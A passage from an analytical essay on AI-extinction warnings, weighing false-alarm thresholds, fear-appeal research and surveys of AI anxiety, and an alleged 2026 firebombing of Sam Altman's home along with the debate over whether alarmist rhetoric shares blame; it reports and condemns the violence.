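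Price concludes from this low bar that people who want to dismiss a risk of extinction should have to prove more than people who want to investigate it. He compares this to criminal courts, which demand more of the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In his view, an expert who dismisses the risk must ask how likely they are to be wrong, and whether that chance is small enough when the stakes are this high.

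Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI risks. He replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that people who must decide have to work with rough expert judgements. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price thinks this objection is reasonable in general and that the remedy is to rely on experts, but he considers it irrelevant to AI because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny.

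That reply works against a critic who accepts the experts' numbers, but less well against Pinker, who thinks the numbers reflect the experts' moods. Price's principle also concerns whether to take a risk seriously, which might mean paying for research or just hearing the warning out. The *Challenger* engineers were privately advising a few managers, and following their advice would have meant delaying the launch. Frightening the public does more harm, partly by making people less likely to believe the next person who has to give a warning.

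### When to sound the alarm

Weather forecasters have worked out how to weigh the cost of a false alarm against the cost of a missed one. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) gives an example in which six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help the boy, for a total of $60. A wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above $60 divided by $600, or 10 percent, and up to nine in ten of his alarms may be false even if he does his job perfectly.

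A slightly different calculation separates the harm of a false alarm (c) from the loss that people avoid by heeding a true one (L). If the probability of disaster is p, sounding the alarm has an expected harm of (1 − p) × c, and keeping quiet has an expected harm of p × L. The alarm is worth sounding when p is greater than c/(c + L). If L is a thousand times c, this threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. The formula expresses Price's principle, because the threshold falls towards zero as L grows.

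Now suppose that a false alarm also makes people respond less to the next warning. Let d be the share of the response that is lost, say 10 percent, and q the chance that the next warning is true, say 5 percent. If the next danger is as large as this one, the false alarm adds an expected loss of d × q × L, which is 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000, or 5. The total expected loss from a false alarm goes from 1 to 6, and the threshold rises to 6/1,006, or about 0.6 percent.

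A larger disaster no longer pushes the threshold to zero, because it also makes it more costly to be ignored next time. However large L is, the threshold stays above dq/(1 + dq), which with these numbers is about 0.5 percent. The numbers are invented, and different ones give quite different answers:

| Assumptions | Sound the alarm above |
|---|---|
| Avoidable loss of 1,000, no loss of trust | 0.1% |
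| The same loss, and a false alarm cuts the next response by 10 percent | 0.6% |
| The same loss, and after a false alarm nobody responds to the next warning | 4.9% |
| Avoidable loss of only 10 now but 1,000 next time, with the next response cut by 10 percent | 37.5% |

The case in the last row is more like the warnings about GPT-2 than warnings about extinction. If warnings did not reduce trust, a warning about this smaller harm would be worth giving when the harm's probability was above about 9 percent. But the warning would somewhat reduce people's trust in a later, more important one, so the person giving it should be considerably more certain than that.

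Roulston and Smith found that lost trust can matter even more for forecasters who issue warnings all the time. In one of their examples, the simple rule sets the warning threshold at 1 percent, but the best threshold rises to about 30 percent once the public's bad reaction to false alarms is included. Volcanologists reach a more relaxed conclusion. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) estimated that a forecasting model could have cut losses at Mount Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, by about 90 percent while producing 40 false alarms. Their estimate assumes that hikers would still have obeyed warnings after those false alarms. Both results depend on d, and the tornado studies disagree about whether it is above zero.

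The crying-wolf objection is weak against someone who sincerely and reasonably puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, as Hubinger does. On these figures, such a person should speak up even if a false alarm would cause everyone to ignore the next warning. Critics of AI alarmism have to argue that the true probability is far lower, or that heeding the warning would prevent very little. The second argument deserves more attention than it gets, because L counts only the loss that people could avoid. If a public alarm leads only to worry, L is zero and the alarm isn't justified at any probability.

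People who raise the alarm cannot defend it by saying the stakes are so high that any chance is enough. Price's one in ten million is about 50,000 times smaller than the 0.5 percent floor. A risk that small might still justify research, which does little damage to trust if it finds nothing, but it would not justify telling the public to be afraid. Even people with higher estimates have reason to save their strongest warnings for the largest dangers.

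They can also keep d small by choosing their words. Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters state a probability and leave the decision to the listener, since a plain "yes" or "no" depends on an unstated guess about how many false alarms the listener will tolerate. The Washington experiment also found that people responded best to warnings that included a probability. Hubinger gave a probability, a ten-year period, and a clear statement that the risk from present models is low. Coxon's remark that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" is equally compatible with an uneventful 2030, but it gives no probability, and it is the line that more than a hundred million people may have seen.

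## Whether fear moves people to act, to give up or into distress

The effect of public alarm about AI, beyond worry itself, depends on what frightened people do. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s, mostly using warnings about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. Much less research deals with AI, and most of it measures what people believe or say they would do.

### Threat and efficacy

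*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises the extended parallel process model, the usual explanation of how fear appeals work. According to this model, people who hear a warning judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They also judge efficacy, which is whether the recommended action works and whether they could carry it out. If both threat and efficacy seem high, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If the threat seems high but nothing seems likely to help, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message.

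A leaflet about tetanus can describe a horrible death because it can also recommend a vaccine. Coxon's post described a threat to everyone, but his main request was to AI researchers, so the post gave most readers nothing to do. The model predicts that many of them would look away. Gowers also looked away, but because he feared he would have to do something.

*Appeal to fear in health care* describes work from 1953 in which Janis and Feshbach found that anxious listeners may stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker, or forget and minimise what they heard. Some of the hostility towards doomers may be of this kind, but the critics could still be right, and explaining Pinker's objections as a defence against fear does not answer them.

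### Experiments on fear appeals

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder message or none.

Frightening messages moved people towards the recommended position, but the average effect was fairly small, at 0.29 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who received the more frightening message would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58 percent of the time.

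Fear appeals that assured people they could do something effective had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without that assurance. Even the latter did some good, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of fear appeal that reliably backfired. They also found no benefit from raising fear beyond a moderate level, although that estimate was imprecise and based on only 21 samples. These results count against the claim that frightening people about AI must paralyse them, but they also give campaigners little reason to make an already frightening message more frightening.

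Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, found across 158 comparisons that fear appeals worked better when they told people the recommended action was effective. Telling people they were capable of doing it made no detectable difference, but only one of the 84 papers they analyzed had tested this separately. The study does not independently confirm the earlier one, because Albarracín worked on both and the two share many experiments.

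People who warn about AI will find it hard to honestly assure their audience that acting will reduce the danger. A vaccine protects the person who takes it, but a letter to a legislator reduces the risk from AI only if enough other people write, the legislature responds, the resulting law works and companies elsewhere don't carry on as before. Fear appeals were also about twice as effective at prompting one-time actions as repeated ones, so a campaign may find it easier to collect signatures than to keep volunteers.

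There is less evidence on actual behaviour than these totals suggest. For nearly four-fifths of the samples in Tannenbaum's analysis, researchers measured the outcome on the day people saw the message, and for many they measured only attitudes or intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

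Sometimes fear appeals don't even change people's intentions. In an experiment reported in *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, people who read a more threatening article felt slightly more threatened by the virus but were no more willing to take precautions. The article may have added little to what they had already learned from the pandemic.

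Health organisations still disagree about fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, America's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Albarracín herself advised against using fear alone. She told Medical Xpress in *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) that training people in the skills they need would probably work better in most cases.

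### What gloomy messages did for the climate

Climate change is a better comparison for AI than tetanus is, because no individual can do much about it alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One message used gloomy information to provoke negative emotion. The control group read a literary passage.

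The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a climate message on social media, and willingness to do tedious work. Participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page completed. The experiment led to the planting of 333,333 trees.

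The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share by 12.1 percent, more than any other message. But no message got people to plant more trees, and the gloomy one seems to have made them plant fewer.

Fatigue may explain part of the fall in tree planting, because the messages that reduced it also took the longest to get through. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, five of the other messages appeared to increase tree planting, but the gloomy one did not.

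Gloom also seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate. Most participants already believed in it strongly, so this effect barely changed the overall average. It matters for anyone planning to frighten the public about AI, because far fewer people are convinced that AI could cause extinction. Still, the reasons climate sceptics resist a carbon tax may not apply to rules for AI companies.

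These results fit the reaction to Coxon's post, which many people shared but few could act on. Sharing may still be useful if the warning reaches someone with more power, such as a senator. If one in 10,000 of the post's 115 million views had led someone to write to a legislator, legislators would have received 11,500 letters. The average effect on ordinary readers can therefore leave out much of what a warning achieves.

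### Which AI warnings people find persuasive

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should say less about extinction and more about jobs and children. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using 18 short messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

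Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A ranking like this shows which messages people prefer to others, but not how many people any message would move to act. One theme has to come last even if all six would move many people. Respondents didn't have to sign anything, and people are often wrong about what would persuade them. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single bad one could lower a theme's score. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

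The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk; Blue State, a communications agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have an interest in showing that a campaign like the one they propose would work. But they believe that AI could cause extinction, so they were not trying to discredit that warning.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why talk of extinction might fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble caring about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first reason draws on terror management theory, which holds that people defend their self-esteem and their view of the world when reminded that they will die.

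Tannenbaum and colleagues had already tested several of that theory's predictions about when mentioning death should help or hurt a fear appeal, and the data supported none of them. When researchers measured the result on the same day, messages that used the word "death" had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that didn't. Mentioning death may therefore weaken a message somewhat, but people don't seem to reject the message altogether.

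Trippenbach and colleagues address one counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that helped to mobilise the public even though nobody watching had lived through such a war. They reply that people knew about Hiroshima and that many still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is why the film succeeded, extinction warnings could become more persuasive as AI causes more visible incidents. The survey took place nine months before the Hugging Face attack, so its results may be out of date.

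Campaigning about jobs instead of extinction has problems too. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs might therefore lead them to retrain instead of protesting. Campaigners who mainly fear extinction but talk about jobs because it polls better also risk looking dishonest when the public finds out.

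### An evening at Harvard

People who hear the case that AI could cause human extinction at length become more worried, at least in the short term. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

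Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked people for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent. People chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one, which makes the rise look larger than it was. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of the participants did not change their answer.

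Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This might mean that the argument is less convincing to people who know the objections, or that the experts had already heard it, but ten people are too few to tell.

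The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, so some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to him.

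The event changed what people believed, as the extinction headlines did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The survey did not cover what they intended to do or how they felt. Kestin and Soares, or anyone organising a similar event, could learn more by asking the audience three months later whether they had written to a legislator, given money, changed their plans or lost sleep.

### Fear of extinction and fear for jobs

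After Coxon's resignation, reporters began asking therapists about AI. Jenny and Justin Matthews, married therapists who treat anxiety, said in CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) that more of their clients were anxious about it. Justin Matthews described people with "catastrophic thoughts" who were no longer present with their friends and family, but he thought much of the anxiety came from uncertainty about the job market. Of the two students interviewed for the same story, one worried about relying too much on AI and the other about privacy.

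The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* summarises a New York Times report on Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley. Thompson said that fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day, even with clients outside the technology industry, and that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. The sociologist Sherry Turkle compared the mood to depression over climate change, in which people feel that something is deeply wrong but that acting is futile. The extended parallel process model would predict a similar response.

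Therapists can describe distress that a survey would miss, but they see only people who seek help, and clients tend to talk about whatever is in the news. The claim in KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) that one in four Americans is anxious about AI deserves less weight than therapists' accounts. Thriveworks, which sells therapy, wrote the article, and it combines existential dread with worries about jobs, privacy and the climate.

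The most widely quoted figures come from the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), which reports that 55 percent of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 29 percent in 2022. CBS News used these numbers in a story that opened with talk of human extinction. But Pew had asked about the increased use of AI in daily life, and did so more than two months before Coxon resigned.

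Pew also asked whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Comparing the answers by age suggests that jobs have a lot to do with the recent rise:

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 | The same, 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | The same, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
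| 65 and over | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Concern rose most among the youngest adults, whose expectations about jobs also worsened most, and fell among people aged 50 to 64, whose expectations changed least. This comparison covers only four age groups, and something else could have caused both changes. But fear of extinction does not easily explain why concern rose among the youngest adults and fell among people aged 50 to 64, since extinction would threaten both groups.

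In an earlier Pew survey, from February 2026, 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 37 percent expected it to have a negative effect on them personally (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Anyone who expected AI to kill everybody within that time should have given both answers, so at least some of those who were pessimistic about society must have had something short of human extinction in mind.

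Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own organisation's survey of five countries in June 2025, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Yet the public ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems. People can tell a pollster they are worried about losing control of AI but rarely think about it otherwise.

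### Looking for lasting harm

To find out whether warnings of extinction make people ill, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and ask about extinction separately from other fears. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that used a German panel survey to follow workers from 2000 to 2020, but it studied the effects of AI at work rather than the effects of warnings about extinction, and it ended two years before ChatGPT appeared. It found that AI had no sizeable effect on workers' well-being or mental health, and that their physical health may have improved slightly, perhaps because their jobs became less strenuous.

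Research on nuclear war may be more relevant. In a study published in 2004, the Finnish researcher Kari Poikolainen and colleagues questioned high school students around the time of the 1991 Gulf War and again about five years later. Those who had often feared nuclear war in high school were roughly twice as likely to have a common mental disorder, such as anxiety or depression, by the second round of questions. This does not prove that the fear made them ill, because teenagers prone to anxiety are likely to worry about nuclear war and much else.

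Researchers could do something similar for AI without waiting five years. Some large panel surveys ask the same people about their mental health every few months, and several must have been under way when Coxon resigned. If distress rose more after September 8 among people who followed the story than among similar people who didn't, and if those who followed it said extinction was what worried them, that would be much better evidence than therapists' impressions.

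### Changing one's life because of AI

A few people have made large decisions because they expect a catastrophe. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Alice Blair, who had enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology two years earlier, had left for fear of not living long enough to graduate. Blair then took a job at the Center for AI Safety. The same month, The Atlantic reported that Soares was not saving for retirement because he did not expect the world to be around.

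Reporters look for unusual cases like these, so they are weak evidence of how common such decisions are. Not all of them show people giving up, either. Blair left university to work on the problem, which is the response a fear appeal is supposed to produce, though Blair could lose a lot by leaving if the danger turns out to be small. Soares has spent years trying to prevent the outcome he expects. In the survey that Pinker cited, many pessimists wanted to concentrate on themselves and those they love, which is closer to resignation. A few frightened people have turned to violence, which is a different kind of harm.

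Most estimates of the risk do not justify such drastic decisions. If Hubinger is right that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, a young person still has a 90 percent chance of surviving the decade and may need a degree and a pension afterwards. Even at 50 percent, going without savings would be reckless. Only someone nearly certain of doom, or who expects AI to make money unnecessary, has a strong reason to stop saving.

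The decision not to have children is harder to judge, because people who make it may be thinking of the child's prospects as well as their own. The best evidence again comes from climate change. In a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, published by Caroline Hickman and colleagues in 2021, 39 percent said that climate change made them hesitant to have children. People who hesitate at that age may still have children later, so the figure is not a forecast of births. A survey about AI would also have to distinguish parents' fear that a child might die from their fear that the child might never find work.

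### Is distress a mark against the warning?

People who think the warnings are justified can fairly reply that a warning may cause anxiety and still be right. A doctor who finds a tumour will frighten the patient, but that fear isn't evidence that the tumour is harmless or that the doctor should have kept quiet. Jenny Matthews, who treats anxiety, called concern about AI "reasonable".

The reply works because the doctor can usually offer treatment and a biopsy can show whether the tumour is there. Even a true diagnosis distresses patients, and a good doctor takes care over how to deliver it. If a doctor told a full waiting room "you could be dead by the end of the decade", and most of the people there could do nothing about it, they would complain even if the statement was accurate.

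Unlike most other harms of a false alarm, distress also results from true warnings. Leaving aside lost trust, the probability threshold for sounding the alarm was c/(c + L), where c is the harm of a false alarm and L is the avoidable loss. If every warning also causes distress s, the threshold becomes (c + s)/(c + L). If L is 1,000 times c and s is 10 times c, the threshold rises from about 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent.

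Distress is a weak objection to a warning that could help save many lives, but a strong one when the warning reaches only people who can do nothing about the risk. The same warning might be justified in a briefing to legislators but hard to justify in a video for 14-year-olds.

### Advice for the frightened

Jenny and Justin Matthews advise people to limit how much they read about AI and not to do research just to calm a worry. For panic, they recommend an exercise in which people name things they can see, feel, hear, smell and taste. They also suggest focusing on what one can control "until we have more concrete, undeniable information". Campaigners would object that undeniable information about superintelligence might come too late. That is a fair criticism of a government that waits, but an anxious student doesn't make anybody safer by reading more about AI.

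Other therapists focus more on loss of meaning. The psychologist Yuxin Sun, quoted in the New York Times and again in The Week, suggests that clients ask themselves what they won't hand over to AI. The Week also cites advice in Psychology Today to distinguish goals from values, since AI might make someone's career plans pointless without changing what they care about. This advice seems more useful to a translator who fears losing work than to someone who fears extinction.

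Some people who worry about extinction themselves still give conventional advice. In 2023 thezvi wrote a guide for readers frightened of AI, telling them to mostly keep saving for retirement and to have children if they wanted them. He argued that normal life might well continue, and that children are worth having even if the world then ends.

Therapists tell people to concentrate on what they can control, which can include the action on AI that campaigners want. The experts in the New York Times report recommend doing what one can in private or public life. Someone who writes to a legislator or joins a local group has done something about the danger and may also feel less helpless. The research on fear appeals suggests that campaigners should end a frightening message with a specific request of that kind, provided they can honestly say it might work.

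## Violence by people who fear AI, and who is answerable for it

At about four in the morning on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set an outside gate on fire but hurt nobody. Later that morning police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. He had written that AI would lead to "our impending extinction", according to court documents quoted by Fortune. Within hours people were arguing about whether those who warn of extinction from AI shared the blame.

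### The case against Moreno-Gama

Prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he went from Altman's house to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police say he was carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI executives and investors and included an admission that he had tried to kill Altman. The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* quotes a line in which he says he "must lead by example" if he is going to urge others to kill.

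Moreno-Gama faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists further state charges, including attempted arson. He pleaded not guilty in state court on May 5 (Newsday, 2026). His lawyer, Diamond Ward, calls the case a "property crime, at best".

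Ward also says that Moreno-Gama is autistic and was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. ABC7's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a court heard on July 8 that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), though the defence was not seeking it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police had also been trying to find out whether he had help.

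Moreno-Gama's beliefs are easier to establish, because he gave an interview in January to Longview Investigations for a podcast about AI. He said Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and the campaigner Connor Leahy had persuaded him, and that the other side mostly lacked good answers. He thought artificial general intelligence would probably end the human race. When asked whether people should stop this by whatever means necessary, he paused for a long time and said "no comment". When asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person would not make much difference.

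Moreno-Gama had already told one of the reporters that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering a health insurance executive in 2024. Moreno-Gama said he disagreed with what Mangione did but found it interesting that so many people excused it. He was also personally hostile to Altman. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that his blog accused Altman of serious crimes without support.

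### Threats and attacks with other motives

The clearest earlier case is Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, a small group that protests outside AI companies. In November 2025, callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people, and OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that he had allegedly assaulted another leader of the group during a dispute in which he suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April. *You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post by a campaigner who had phoned AI companies to warn them about Kirchner, calls this the first credible threat of violence made in the name of AI safety.

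Critics also mention the Zizians, a cult-like group on the edge of the rationalist movement that has been linked to six deaths. The group's leader, Ziz LaSota, came to see AI as a threat to humanity and to accept violence as a way to stop it. But the dead include a landlord, a Border Patrol agent and a married couple, none of whom built AI, so these killings are weak evidence of what fear of extinction leads to.

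Other incidents had different motives or no established motive. Two days after the fire, police arrested two people over gunfire near Altman's house. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counted this as a second attack, but OpenAI said it was unrelated and that there was no sign anyone had targeted the house. That month someone also shot at the home of a city councillor in Indianapolis and left a note reading "no data centers", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, but people object to data centres for many reasons, including their electricity bills. On the other side, the AI critic Gary Marcus said in April that an investor had called for violence against him.

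Much of the approval for the attack on Altman also seems to have come from people who were not thinking about extinction. Fortune quotes Instagram and TikTok comments such as "Finally some good news on my feed", and links them to anger over jobs, power bills and harm to children. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, thezvi found these comments the most frightening reaction, partly because they came from the general public and resembled the response to the killing of the insurance executive.

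### Apocalyptic belief and violence

Jordyn Abrams makes the best-developed case that AI alarmism can lead to violence in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026). Abrams argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk, and are therefore more willing to support or commit extreme acts against whatever threatens them. They may also feel that ordinary ethical rules no longer apply. Abrams points to the Islamic State, which used an apocalyptic vision to create urgency, to white supremacists who hope to hasten society's collapse, and to Ted Kaczynski, who carried out bombings for nearly 20 years to try to bring down industrial society.

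All of these examples are violent, so they cannot show how often apocalyptic belief leads to violence. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. Most presumably expect God to bring about the end and see no reason to stop it. People who fear AI, however, think that particular companies are causing the danger and that people could prevent it.

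In *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), the scholar of religion Catherine Wessinger compared several groups that expected the end of the world. Some had a revolutionary ideology that called for violence. Others became violent when internal problems threatened to destroy them, and some died in confrontations with authorities who thought they were dangerous. Her work suggests that what a group believes about its enemies and how outsiders treat it matter at least as much as its belief in an approaching catastrophe.

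Opposition to abortion may be the closest comparison, because many Americans believe that identifiable doctors are killing innocent children in large numbers. Anti-abortion extremists have murdered at least 11 people in the United States since 1993 and have bombed or burned many clinics. A sincere belief that someone is committing mass murder can lead to killing, even when most of the movement condemns it. But only a handful of the tens of millions of people who have held that belief for decades have killed for it.

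*You can't trust violence* prefers to compare AI campaigners with environmentalists, whose movement is larger and older and has produced some arson and sabotage but very few attacks on people. It suggests, as a hunch, that movements usually turn violent when the authorities violently suppress them, and admits that the clinic bombings are a counterexample.

Abrams is probably right that apocalyptic language adds to the risk of violence, at least among people who are already unstable or looking for a cause. The size of the effect is unknown and can't be estimated from one suspect who may have been psychotic.

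### If everyone is going to die, why not?

After the attack, some people who reject the warnings about AI argued that anyone who believes those warnings should approve of it. Thezvi collected examples, including a claim that if believers are unwilling to be violent, "it means they are cowards". On this view, campaigners who condemn violence must be either insincere or inconsistent.

The argument that the stakes justify violence assumes that violence would reduce the danger. If it increases the danger, larger stakes count against it. Suppose an attack made an international agreement on AI slightly harder to reach and so raised the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With 8.2 billion people alive, that would be an expected loss of 820,000 lives.

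In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that violence would fail. If the head of an AI company tried to shut it down, the company would replace them, and if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips. He says a ban has to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in California, and only governments can impose such a ban. Being certain of the danger doesn't make violence effective, he argues, just as "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer" however certain a parent is that their child is dying.

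A commenter objected that an attacker might hope to gain time by removing someone who drives the AI race. But an attack on one person is unlikely to delay an entire industry, and any delay would have to outweigh the loss of public sympathy. Nate Soares, quoted in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, says that when people kill for a cause, leaders who then support it feel like cowards giving in to terrorists. *You can't trust violence* adds that governments might respond by suppressing dissent and treating AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and cooperation between countries harder.

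The evidence that violence backfires is weaker than Yudkowsky suggests. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, but those campaigns were for independence or a change of regime, not a law on computer chips. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* described a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Reading about nonviolent protest increased support for the protesters' cause by 0.25 standard deviations, while reading about violent protest changed it by −0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. This suggests that violence doesn't increase support for a cause, though such experiments cannot measure fear or a government's response.

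Some critics said that campaigners condemned murder only on the grounds that it doesn't work, and so would have to reconsider if it did. Thezvi replies that people dwell on the practical argument because the moral one is obvious, and writes that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". Years earlier, Yudkowsky had also argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that people are good at finding noble excuses for seizing power or hurting others, so someone who has reasoned their way to murder should conclude that the reasoning has gone wrong. This partly answers Cegłowski, who worried about people who act on long chains of abstract argument.

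### The airstrike sentence

Yudkowsky's best-known remark about force is from a 2023 *Time* article, in which he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was describing how countries might enforce a treaty. He distinguishes this from private violence by arguing that a good law makes force predictable, so people can avoid it by obeying. A country that had been warned could avoid an airstrike by shutting the data centre down, but nobody can predict what a stranger with a grievance will do.

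The engineer John Alioto, in a debate with the podcast host Shapira, argued that the sentence was violent rhetoric and had helped create the conditions for the attack on Altman. Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's fears, replied that calling for a law is not calling for lawless violence. Shapira is right about what the sentence meant. Most people accept that police may do things a neighbour may not. Someone who wants courts to jail burglars is not inviting a mob to beat them up.

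A writer can be clear and still choose an example that people will remember without its context. Yudkowsky complains that opponents invented a quotation in which he proposes "nuking datacenters". A commenter pointed out that he did once talk in an interview about a treaty that involved nuclear weapons. He has since withdrawn the remark and apologized.

### What campaigners and critics said

The main campaign groups quickly condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI, an international campaign to halt the most advanced AI, also had to address its link to Moreno-Gama, who had used its public server on the chat service Discord for about two years. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on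 Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence, that moderators warned him over one ambiguous message, and that he had no role in the organisation. The political website Garry's List says he held "six community roles". Both statements could be true, because a "role" on Discord may be only a label attached to a user's name.

Garry's List called such incidents the "predictable endpoint of a specific ideology". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who co-wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want to destroy technology with people who want to regulate it. He thought ignoring their concerns could feed resentment.

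PauseAI similarly defends itself by arguing that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. This is plausible, but Moreno-Gama had found two groups that rejected violence and, if the allegations are true, neither restrained him. On the other hand, if such a group had talked someone out of an attack, nobody would hear about it.

Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Platformer pointed out that he and other heads of AI companies had done a good deal to escalate the rhetoric. Abrams's examples of apocalyptic language include statements by Altman and Musk, so if people who use frightening language are answerable for violence, some of the industry's leaders share the blame.

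### Causing, foreseeing and being responsible

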